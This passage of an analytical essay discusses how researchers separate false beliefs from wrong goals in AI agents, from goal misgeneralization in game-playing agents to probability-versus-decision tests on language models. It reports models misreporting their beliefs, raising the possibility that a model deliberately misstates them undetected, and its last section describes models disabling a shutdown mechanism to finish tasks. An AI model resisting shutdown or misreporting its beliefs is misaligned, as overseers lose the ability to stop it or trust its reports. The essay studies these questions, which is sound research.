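Mini and colleagues could also steer the mouse by changing one number out of 32,768. They set a high value at a chosen spot in one of the channels, and the mouse often went there, even in mazes with no cheese. They call these channels representations of a goal. But the channels track where the cheese is, so one could equally say that they had given the network a false belief about where to find the cheese.

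An apparent preference can also come from how a network detects colour. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, as though it preferred matching colour to matching shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gave agents trained on this task a choice between a green line and a red one. The line they chose correlated clearly with whether they had favoured the gem or the red line. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, so a network can find a yellow target by detecting either colour, but only a network that detects red will also find a red line. The paper attributes the agents' apparent preference for shape to which colour channel they happened to use.

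### Networks that may have neither beliefs nor goals

Both accounts assume that the network has beliefs and goals. Langosco's group used model-free training, which rewards good moves but does not require the network to predict where they lead. A rule such as "go right, and jump if there is something in the way" would produce much of what the CoinRun agent does without representing the coin. Armstrong's script, which has neither beliefs nor goals, collected nearly as many coins. The mismatch between the actor and the critic over the wall also gives reason to doubt that the system has a single goal.

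Some game-playing networks plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes how one of them plans in the puzzle game Sokoban. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, which an observer who knows the goals can extract from its policy. But the CoinRun agent learned only one task, so this theorem gives no reason to think it has such a model.

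Describing a network as having a goal can still be useful even if the network does not plan. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives the example of a network that chooses moves in the board game Go without looking ahead. Saying that the network wants to win is a much shorter description than a list of its weights. But this reasoning supports attributing beliefs as much as attributing goals, so it does not favour the wrong-goal account.

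### What the definitions assume about belief

*Agents and Devices* also contains the test on which Langosco and colleagues base their formal definition of goal misgeneralization. An observer considers whether a path was produced by a "device", which reacts to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed table, or by an "agent", which heads for some goal. The observer starts by giving each explanation a probability of one half, calculates how probable the path is under each, and updates with Bayes' rule.

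Langosco's group tried the test on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, and it separated goal-directed behaviour from undirected behaviour. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path straight to the goal's old location came from an agent, the same as for a path to its real location. It gave a probability of only 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

Orseau's formula does not separate a wrong goal from a false belief. Suppose a character takes ten steps to the right along a corridor, and after the fourth step it passes a ladder that leads to a coin. It can move in four directions. An observer doesn't know how often it makes mistakes and starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. If the character's goal is the end of the corridor, all ten steps are correct, and the formula gives the path a probability of 1/11. If its goal is the coin, only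 the first four steps are correct, and the probability is about 1 in 1.7 million. The observer concludes that the character wanted to reach the end. But if it wanted the coin and believed the coin was at the end, all ten steps were correct given that belief, and the probability is again 1/11.

The test as Langosco's group used it leaves out this third explanation, because it calculates the best moves for each goal from the real map. The general theory by Orseau and colleagues allows for an agent that has an imperfect model and updates it, but their experiments also use the real map. If the test included the false belief, the result would be a tie that only the observer's prior could break.

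For other environments, Langosco and colleagues mention a common formula in which a path's probability is proportional to e raised to the reward it earns. If the goal is a coin worth 10, a path that collects it is about 22,000 times as probable as one that misses it. This formula also assumes that the agent's beliefs are true, because it uses the reward the agent earned rather than the reward it expected.

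The researchers also mention the option of training new agents on a candidate reward and seeing what paths they take. This could reverse the conclusion about CoinRun. Agents trained on the coin reward in the original levels do run past moved coins, so wanting the coin would explain the failure as well as any other goal. The researchers did not calculate any of these probabilities for the video games. They considered it enough to find a plausible unintended goal that fitted the behaviour, and accept that others might fit too.

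Shah and colleagues say that behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system, without further tuning, performs the task that goal describes well in the real environment. An agent that looks for the coin in the wrong place collects few coins, so its behaviour is not consistent with the goal of collecting them, whatever it believes. If a little tuning would correct the belief, the agent also meets their requirement that it be capable of the intended task. A false belief that is easy to correct can therefore count as goal misgeneralization.

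In another example, Shah and colleagues turned the view of the agent with the coloured spheres upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map, and they classified this as a capability failure. The upside-down view presumably misled the agent about where everything was. Under their definition, a false belief that makes an agent's behaviour disorderly results in a capability failure, but an agent that a false belief leads smoothly to the wrong place can count as having the wrong goal. The definition in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, which refers only to policies, has the same difficulty. Anyone who uses one of these definitions in effect applies half of Davidson's principle of charity, assuming that the agent's beliefs are true and leaving its goal open.

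### Prediction and repair

An engineer may not mind this, as long as calling something a wrong goal helps predict what the agent will do and choose a repair. Ngo and colleagues defend the distinction on the ground that it helps engineers choose a repair. One of their examples is PlaNet, an agent with three learned models. One estimates the current state from past observations, another predicts the effects of actions, and the third predicts reward. PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, scores them with these models and refines its plan. A false belief would be an error in one of the first two models, and a wrong goal would be an error in the reward model. An engineer could test and retrain each model separately, but would need to know which one was wrong, because better predictions can do harm when the goal is wrong.

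The wrong-goal account also better predicts the agent's behaviour in CoinRun. If the agent's goal is to go right, it should run past a visible coin and keep pushing against the end wall, and it does. An agent that wanted the coin and could recognise it should turn back.

The largest recent experiment also supports this use of goals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes, some on two different targets in succession. They then tested which object each agent chose in all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Nothing in training required consistent preferences between unfamiliar objects. Yet for agents trained without distracting objects, a single score per object correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing. Preferences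 from the first stage of training often survived the second. The researchers could also predict an agent's preferences from its training history, using 57 numbers fitted once for all the agents.

But these scores do not show whether the agents valued the unfamiliar objects or mistook them for familiar ones. In the simplest version of Brown and Young's model, after training on one target, the score of a new object is

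(score of the target) × (similarity of the new object to the target).

The target itself has a similarity of 1, so a similarity of 0.5 could mean that the agent values a red ring half as much as the red cross it was trained to find, or that it thinks there is a 50% chance that the ring is a cross. The model also allows negative similarities, which cannot be probabilities, so mistaken identity cannot explain every score. Brown and Young did not try to separate the two explanations, and their predictions do not depend on which is right.

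The argument about repairs is weaker for a network without separate parts. Training the CoinRun agent on levels with moved coins may teach it to recognise coins away from the wall, to seek them, or both, so its improvement does not show what was wrong before.

Armstrong and colleagues came closer to repairing the goal alone. Their algorithm compared images from the training levels with images from new levels, where it received no rewards, and proposed two possible goals, getting to the right and getting the coin. A person could then choose the coin by picking one of two pictures. After more training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. The person's choice gave information only about the goal. But the algorithm had already used the new images to learn what a coin looks like in other places, so the repair may also have corrected a failure to recognize the coin.

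*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training an agent to minimise its largest expected regret, or shortfall from the best possible reward, across the possible levels. If the coin is away from the wall in one level out of a thousand, ignoring it there barely lowers an agent's average reward. Under the proposed method, that rare level matters as much as any other. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy. An engineer can use this method without deciding whether a false belief or a wrong goal would have caused the failure.

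The two kinds of repair can overlap even in agents that plan explicitly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose intermediate targets for themselves and estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that correcting false beliefs about which targets are reachable reduces misgeneralization of both capabilities and goals, because the agent is then less likely to choose a bad target.

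A change of goal can also expose a previously harmless false belief. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models trained on recordings of experts performing a task. A model trained on pushing a T-shaped block does badly when the task is to avoid the block, although this requires only familiar kinds of movement. The recordings contained too few of the combinations of positions and actions that the new task needs. A planner with such a model could fail even if it had exactly the goal its designers gave it.

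### Comparing an agent's moves with its own map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure how many of an agent's mistakes came from false beliefs. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a complete text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square. They also trained a probe, a separate program, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps usually put the agent and the goal near their true positions but were vague about the walls. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed map had been the true one. The researchers conclude that inaccurate representations, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the model's failures.

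That share is uncertain. Two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck. In the most maze-like grids, where such matches are less likely, the figure fell to 37.4%. The model's moves also fitted the real grid (about 87%) better than the reconstructed one (82.5%), so the probe must have introduced some errors. When the researchers altered the model's activity in a single layer at the positions used for the probe, its moves did not change, so the model may not use the information that the probe reads there.

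Arghal and colleagues also put a key in a grid with no door, where it was useless, and the same model picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its wrong moves, 75% went towards the key. The map showed that there was no door, so a false belief could again explain this only if the model had misread the map. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in its instructions.

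Researchers can sort mistakes more directly when players explain themselves. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) collects recordings of people thinking aloud as they play games whose rules they have to discover, along with the written reasoning of language models playing the same games. The researchers record a false belief when a player accepts a rule that the game does not follow. They record failed plans and wrong key presses separately, and note when a player is unsure of a level's goal. Nobody could sort the mistakes of Langosco's networks this way, because those networks had no way to say what they were trying to do.

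## Language models: asking for beliefs and correcting them

An observer can ask a language model what it takes to be true. Suppose a medical assistant built on one stops questioning a patient too early and misses an illness. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, describe two possible causes. The assistant may have been too confident of its diagnosis, or it may have counted every further question as a burden on the patient. A developer who knew how likely the assistant thought each diagnosis could choose the right correction. But the probability the assistant states when asked is just more generated text, and it may have nothing to do with why the assistant stopped.

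To get honest probabilities from people, experimenters often pay them. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe a rule that pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if an event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not, where x is the probability the person stated. Someone who believes the event has a probability of 0.7 expects 79 cents for stating 0.7 and only 75 cents for stating 0.9. The rule works because people want money, but a language model can't receive money, and nobody knows whether it would want any.

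### Comparing what a model states with what it does

Yamin and colleagues looked for tests that would work whatever the model's goals. They gave models short descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, with no record of that answer, they gave the same description and asked the model to diagnose the condition, diagnose its absence or defer. The separation kept the model from adjusting its decision to fit the probability it had stated, as people may do when they have just stated a belief.

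The patient cases came from real records of heart disease and diabetes, and from two statistical models that a paediatric expert had built, one of feverish infants and one of crying infants. The researchers used 200 cases for each of the four conditions and repeated the questions five times. They knew which patients had the condition.

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's stated belief includes all the information about the patient that its action reveals. Suppose the model states a 0.3 probability of illness for each of 100 patients, and diagnoses 20 of them as ill and the other 80 as not ill. If the stated probability reflects all the information behind the diagnoses, illness should be equally common in both groups, at 30% for instance. If instead 12 of the 20 are ill (60%) and 18 of the 80 are ill (22.5%), the diagnoses distinguish between patients who were given the same probability,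 so the model used information that it left out of its answer.

The observer does not need to know the model's utility function. A model whose utility function heavily penalizes missing an illness will diagnose it more often, but the penalty won't help it distinguish sick patients from healthy ones that it gives the same probability of illness.

The monotonicity test checks whether decisions shift with the stated belief. As the probability of illness rises, the model should move towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. Suppose the model diagnoses illness, defers and diagnoses no illness in these proportions:

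- 0%, 40% and 60% of the time when it states 0.1
- 10%, 80% and 10% when it states 0.5
- 70%, 30% and 0% when it states 0.9

If a diagnosis of illness scores 1, deferral 0.5 and a diagnosis of no illness 0, the average scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.85. These rise with the stated probability, so the model passes. The researchers use a computer to search for scores that make the averages rise, rather than choosing the scores in advance, and the model fails only if no such scores exist. For example, a model that made the same choices at stated probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 but different ones at 0.5 would fail whatever it valued.

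Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests together capture everything such data can show without assumptions about the utility function. A model passes both tests if and only if some nearly rational agent that sincerely held the stated beliefs would behave in exactly the same way. "Nearly rational" covers agents that sometimes choose worse actions, including those that follow the Boltzmann rule.

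The proof's one restriction on the utility function is that it may depend only on what the agent does and whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the patient's description. Without this restriction, one could explain any behaviour by supposing that the model values whichever action it takes for each description, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. But a doctor may reasonably care more about missing an illness in a patient of 45 than in one of 75. If a model does too, and its stated probabilities do not fully account for age, it may fail the sufficiency test because of its values. The researchers accept this. They argue that nobody could observe the difference between beliefs about illness and preferences that track illness through the symptoms, and they choose to count both as belief.

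A model can also pass both tests when the probabilities it states differ from the ones it acts on. Suppose it acts on a probability of 0.1 whenever it states 0.25, and distorts every other figure too, but keeps patients in the same order. It will pass because its answers still contain all its information and its decisions still shift with them. Even a model that states 0.9 when it acts on 0.1, and 0.1 when it acts on 0.9, would pass, because the tests allow for an agent that sincerely holds the stated beliefs and wants to make wrong diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues say that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs without the tests detecting it.

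The researchers tested three models from 2025, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and ran GPT-5 at two settings, which let it reason a little or a lot before answering. In all sixteen combinations of model and condition, the decisions contained information that the stated beliefs lacked. To measure how much, the researchers trained a program to predict whether each patient was ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together.

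| Model | Average fall in prediction error from adding the decision | Average margin on the monotonicity test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.15% | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.89% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.11% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.19% | 0.074 |

The margin in the last column is the smallest rise in average score from one group of patients to the next, so a negative number means failure. The margin was clearly above zero in nine of the sixteen combinations and might have been zero in six. Only Llama, on fever, clearly failed. Knowing the decision cut the prediction error by an average of 16.33% for heart disease and 2.07% for fever.

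A model can fail the sufficiency test without withholding information. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probabilities typically varied by about 0.1. If a model acts on a steady belief but reports it with random errors, its decisions will contain information that any single report lacks.

The researchers also told the models that their answers would be scored with a squared-error rule like the one used to pay people. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed about as much as they did when the models were simply asked again. Llama's answers changed by 0.22, more than twice their usual variation, so it is hard to know which to treat as its belief.

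### Inferring costs from decisions

With a stated belief in hand, an observer can try to work out what the model values. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this three months later with the same models and conditions. They describe the model's goal by three costs: F for a false alarm, M for a missed illness and D for deferring. If p is the probability of illness, the expected costs are

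- (1 − p) × F for diagnosing illness
- p × M for diagnosing no illness
- D for deferring.

One decision is compatible with very different beliefs and costs. Suppose a model diagnoses illness in a patient who turns out to be healthy, and that the evidence supported a probability of only 0.2. A cautious model and a pessimistic one could both have made this mistake:

| | Cautious model | Pessimistic model |
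|---|---|---|
| Probability it gives to illness | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Costs of a false alarm, a miss and deferral | 1, 9, 1 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Expected cost of diagnosing illness | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected cost of diagnosing no illness | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Expected cost of deferring | 1 | 1 |
| Decision if it accepts a probability of 0.2 | illness | no illness |

The cautious model has a true belief and raises a false alarm because it assigns a high cost to missing an illness. If its designers consider a miss only slightly worse than a false alarm, it has the wrong goal. The pessimistic model has costs that such designers might accept, but it fails because it overestimates the probability of illness. Since the two models assign the same expected cost to each of the three decisions, they would make each decision equally often even if they chose with some randomness.

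The researchers resolve the ambiguity by asking the model for its probability in a separate conversation. If it answers 0.2, they take it to be the cautious model. Over many patients, they can estimate the costs from the stated probability at which its decisions change. For example, a model that never defers and starts diagnosing illness at a stated probability of 0.25 must treat a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Real models are less regular, so they use the Boltzmann rule and search for the costs that make the observed decisions most probable. Only the ratios between the costs are meaningful.

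They also asked the models for the costs directly, once for each condition in general and again for particular patients. Then they calculated how often a model's decisions were the best ones given its stated beliefs and each set of costs:

| Model | Costs the model reported for the condition | Costs it reported for each patient | Costs fitted to its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
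| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |

The models often reported that a miss was much worse than a false alarm, but acted as though the difference were smaller. Yamin and colleagues conclude that a model's reports about its own goals are a poor guide to its decisions.

The comparison favours the fitted costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions used to test them. In some conditions the models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the fitted costs matched 98.6% of its decisions about diabetes and the self-reported costs matched none, but the fitted costs may have done so well only because the model nearly always deferred.

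The wording of the question also matters, because the researchers asked the models what the relative costs "should be", and in the general version described the task as helping to design a decision support system. A doctor could sincerely answer that a miss should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still not practise that way. The low figures therefore show a gap between the costs a model recommends and those it acts on, but they are weaker evidence that the model cannot describe its own goals.

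An alternative is to ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers when both are certain. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2025, with pairs such as a 10% fall in global poverty and the gift of a horse. The answers do not depend on the model's probabilities, but they may not predict what it does under uncertainty.

### Changing one half and watching the other

If a model's decisions come from separate beliefs and costs, an observer should be able to calculate the effect of changing one while the other stays fixed. Yamin and colleagues tried changing each in turn through the prompt. They used the patients' true conditions to calculate the total cost of the models' decisions under several sets of prescribed costs, and measured how much each prompt change reduced that total.

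To change the goal, the researchers stated the prescribed costs in the prompt. They predicted the improvement from those costs and the model's earlier stated beliefs. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was 0.56, so models with more to gain from better costs generally did gain more. The costs implied by the models' decisions usually moved towards the prescribed ones, but sometimes stopped short, went too far or moved the wrong way. When the researchers replaced the prescribed costs in the calculation with costs fitted to the model's new decisions, the correlation rose to 0.91. They take this to mean that the prompt changed the model's costs, though not always to the prescribed values, and that its beliefs stayed roughly the same.

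To change the model's belief, the researchers put the true probability of illness in the prompt but not the costs. They then predicted the improvement in its decisions from the true probability and the costs fitted to its original decisions. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26, so the relationship was weak and, if anything, negative. When the researchers also refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75.

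Supplying a probability could seem to change a model's preferences. Suppose a model defers so readily that its fitted costs are 1 for a false alarm, 3 for a miss and only 0.05 for deferring. The researchers tell it that a patient has a 0.9 probability of being ill. Diagnosing illness would have an expected cost of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the fitted costs predict that the model will still defer and that its decisions will not improve. If it diagnoses illness instead, it is acting as though deferring now costs more than 0.1, at least twice as much as before. Yamin and colleagues found this pattern across the models, which deferred less when the prompt included a probability, as if the cost of deferring had risen relative to that of a wrong diagnosis.

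The figures of 0.91 and 0.75 come from a calculation that uses costs fitted to the decisions whose effects it is meant to explain, so they are not forecasts. The drop from 0.56 to −0.26 is more informative because both predictions used only what the researchers knew before they changed the prompt. Only the prediction about goals had any success.

Correcting a belief may thus have changed the model's preferences, which is how Yamin and colleagues interpret the result. But another of their experiments suggests that the model may not have been acting on its stated belief in the first place. They gave each model the probability it had stated in a separate conversation. A model already acting on that probability would learn nothing from seeing it, yet the implied costs shifted here too. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions that fitted its stated beliefs and a single set of costs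 rose from 74.6% to 100%, perhaps because it began to act on the stated probability only when shown it. If so, the original estimate of its costs was wrong, because the researchers had fitted it using beliefs the model was not acting on, and the prediction would have failed even if the model's preferences never changed.

The models may also have understood the question differently from the researchers. The prompt asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient, and the researchers counted "no" as a deferral. But a model might take the question to be whether it has enough information to decide. Since a probability appears just above the question, the natural answer would then be "yes", regardless of how bad the model considers a deferral.

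### A stated belief is also an act

All this assumes that the probability a model states is the one it acts on. But stating a probability is an action, so it depends on the model's goals as well as its beliefs. Training may reward cautious or agreeable estimates, and a model may give the answer its evaluator expects, as the theorem on honest reports allows. The answer also depends on what the model takes the words to mean. Davidson added meaning as a third unknown, alongside belief and desire.

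Yamin and colleagues checked how much their fitted costs depend on the stated beliefs. They added random errors that shifted those beliefs by about 10% on average, and the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. When they averaged five answers instead of using one, it changed by less than 2%. They also asked for the probabilities again with a list of costs in the prompt. This changed the fitted costs little for GPT-5 and DeepSeek but more for Llama, whose ratio of misses to false alarms typically changed by 0.59.

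The last check also provides some support for the objection. The costs have no bearing on whether the patient is ill, so listing them should not affect an honest probability. Yet with the costs in the prompt, DeepSeek's answers differed from its usual ones by 0.16, compared with 0.09 when the researchers just repeated the question. For Llama the figures were 0.22 and 0.10. GPT-5 with high reasoning was steadier, at 0.11 and 0.09. Partly for this reason, the researchers used the probabilities obtained without mentioning costs. Those probabilities also did better on the sufficiency test for every model except Llama.

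These checks would not detect a model that always distorts its answers in the same direction. Suppose a model diagnoses illness whenever it acts on a probability above 0.1, and so treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it always states three times the odds it acts on, it states 0.25 when it acts on 0.1. The researchers would conclude that it treats a miss as only three times as bad. Averaging its answers would not help, because they are all too high. The model would also pass the sufficiency and monotonicity tests, because the distortion does not change how the patients rank by probability.

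### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers with access to a language model's internal workings can look for beliefs there instead of relying on its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein think the internal workings are a better place to look than behaviour, because a language model's behaviour is limited and it may not have preferences at all. Researchers can, however, record every number the network computes, alter any of them and run the same question again from the same starting state. They would look for something in the network that marks a claim as true or false, or as more or less probable, and that helps determine what the model writes.

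The usual tool is a probe, like the one that reconstructed Arghal and colleagues' maps, but trained to classify sentences as true or false from the network's internal activity. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. The more fully a representation meets these standards, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

The first is accuracy. On questions where the model ought to know the answer, the beliefs the probe reads should mostly be true, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. This is close to Davidson's principle of charity, as Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's evidence, as Lewis would, but checking whether a statement is true is much easier than working out what a model should believe after reading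 much of the internet.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth on any list of settled facts. The probe might have learned to detect whether a claim is accepted by most people in the West or easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were very accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had been trained on other negations.

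For the beliefs to be coherent, a probe that assigns a high probability to a sentence should assign a low one to its negation. It should also assign the same probability to two sentences that mean the same thing. Researchers can check this without knowing the truth. For instance, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a representation of what most people believe can also be fairly coherent, so a coherent representation might not be the model's own belief.

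Stated beliefs can also be incoherent. Suppose a model says a patient's probability of diabetes is 0.4. It also says the probability is 0.3 if her blood pressure is normal and 0.7 if it is high, and that the two are equally likely. Those later answers imply a probability of 0.5. In their February paper, Yamin and colleagues found that the models made larger errors of this sort than a simple statistical program did. The models whose decisions best fitted their stated beliefs were not consistently the most coherent, so an agent can evidently act on a probability that is inconsistent with its others.

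Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This matters when a model fails in new conditions, because the investigator has to train the probe on questions with known answers and then apply it to those conditions. If the probe then indicates a false belief, either the model is wrong or the probe no longer works.

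The standard of use requires that the representation guide what the model does. Yamin and colleagues say that comparing statements with decisions tests this from outside. Inside a network, researchers can change the representation and see whether the output changes. The maps that Arghal and colleagues reconstructed did not pass this check.

A representation of a goal would also guide behaviour, so the standard of use does not separate beliefs from goals. The cheese channels in Mini and colleagues' maze network could be either. The other standards help more. Whether or not the mouse wants cheese, a belief that the cheese is on the left should be present when the cheese is on the left, and should combine with other beliefs. A goal need not track the truth in this way.

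Internal evidence could therefore show that a model represented a patient as probably healthy while stating that she was probably ill, which its answers alone could never show. But probes rely on assumptions too. Yamin and colleagues point out that many are trained on sentences that people have labelled true or false. Those labels add outside information, so it is hard to be sure whether a probe has found the model's belief or a pattern it learned from the labels. Smith and colleagues warn that a language model's goals are uncertain too. That uncertainty makes the model's behaviour a weaker check on a probe's results.

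### The dispute over shutdown

A disagreement that began in 2025 shows how hard these ideas are to apply to a real failure. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported that some models disabled a shutdown mechanism to keep working, even after instructions to allow the shutdown. Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* mentioned possible "survival drives", but also quoted Palisade admitting that it had no robust explanation.

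Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises Palisade's shutdown results. Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later questions anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time. After Palisade added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, but only 2% of the time when the instruction put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

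A model that resists being stopped might want to survive, or it might care more about finishing the task than about obeying the instruction to stop. It might also want to do what the user most wants, but wrongly believe that the user most wants the task finished.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that the failure is a misunderstanding of this kind. The company's researchers built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with their own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted the model as complying only if it went straight on to the step that would shut it down. Even saving its work first counted as a failure, so their rates are not comparable with Palisade's. Gemini complied 7% of the time without a warning, and 84% when the first message warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply. It complied 100% of the time when the message also gave shutdown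 priority over everything else and explained how to comply. The explanation was necessary because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, apparently thinking that this was how to accept a shutdown.

The researchers then told Gemini that it would be deleted and replaced by a newer model. It still complied every time, as it did when the request to shut down came after it had handed in its answers. The clarified instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

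These results count against a strong desire to survive, since such a desire would not disappear once the maths was finished. They are less good at distinguishing a strong desire to finish the task from a false belief about what the user wants. Suppose a model values finishing the task at 4. Let q be the probability it gives to the user putting shutdown first, and v the value it places on respecting that priority. The model will keep working if q × v is less than 4. A model with q at 0.3 and v at 10 has misread the instructions, while one with q at 1 and v at 3 has understood them but cares more about finishing the maths. In both cases q × v is 3, so the model keeps working.

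If the clarified message changes only what the model believes, it raises q to 1. The model that had misread its instructions then complies, because 10 is more than 4, and the other still resists. Since the real models complied, their failure would have come from what they believed. But a more forceful instruction may also make a model care more about obeying, which would raise v. In the experiments on diagnosis, a prompt that supplied only a probability seemed to change the models' preferences, so an observer can't assume that a clarification changes only beliefs.

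Gemini's written reasoning gives more direct evidence of a false belief. When it failed to comply after a warning, it regularly wrote that it had to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89% of these cases it also wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% in the version without a warning. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might well conclude that the real puzzle is how to take the key and keep playing. This suspicion also weakens the test in which Gemini faced replacement, because a model that thinks it is in a game has no reason to fear for its existence. The researchers say that the set-up has too many complications to provide good evidence for or against self-preservation.

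A commenter on their post doubted that the original instructions were so unclear, since someone told to take a maths quiz, and to let go of their pen if anyone comes for it, would not hide the pen. Another argued that the models may well have recognised that staying on helps with almost any goal, and complied only because they currently give more weight to explicit instructions. Developers, on this view, could not write an exception into the prompt for every unwanted action that this reasoning might lead to. A DeepMind researcher replied that a goal a model takes from its prompt is much less worrying than one it carries from task to task, because the prompt can also tell it to prioritise allowing shutdown.

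Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, attributes the behaviour to a strong drive to complete tasks, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*. Palisade does not defend the idea of a survival drive. Its staff say the task-completion explanation was their hypothesis all along, so DeepMind's results do not contradict it. But they doubt that unclear instructions explain everything, because some models kept resisting after Palisade had spelled out the priority in several ways. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's, where one would expect it to carry more authority, made resistance more common.

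DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's clarified wording in their own test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They take this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. However, they did not test Grok 4, which accounts for most of the resistance that remained in Palisade's results. Thorstad considers those results weak evidence of a general problem because most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen on a single task.

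Palisade also tested one of the reasons in Gemini's written reasoning. Gemini had remarked that the maths problems were very simple, which seemed to support its suspicion that the shutdown was the real puzzle. If that suspicion was guiding the models, harder problems should have made them resist less. Palisade switched to competition problems and found almost no difference in resistance.
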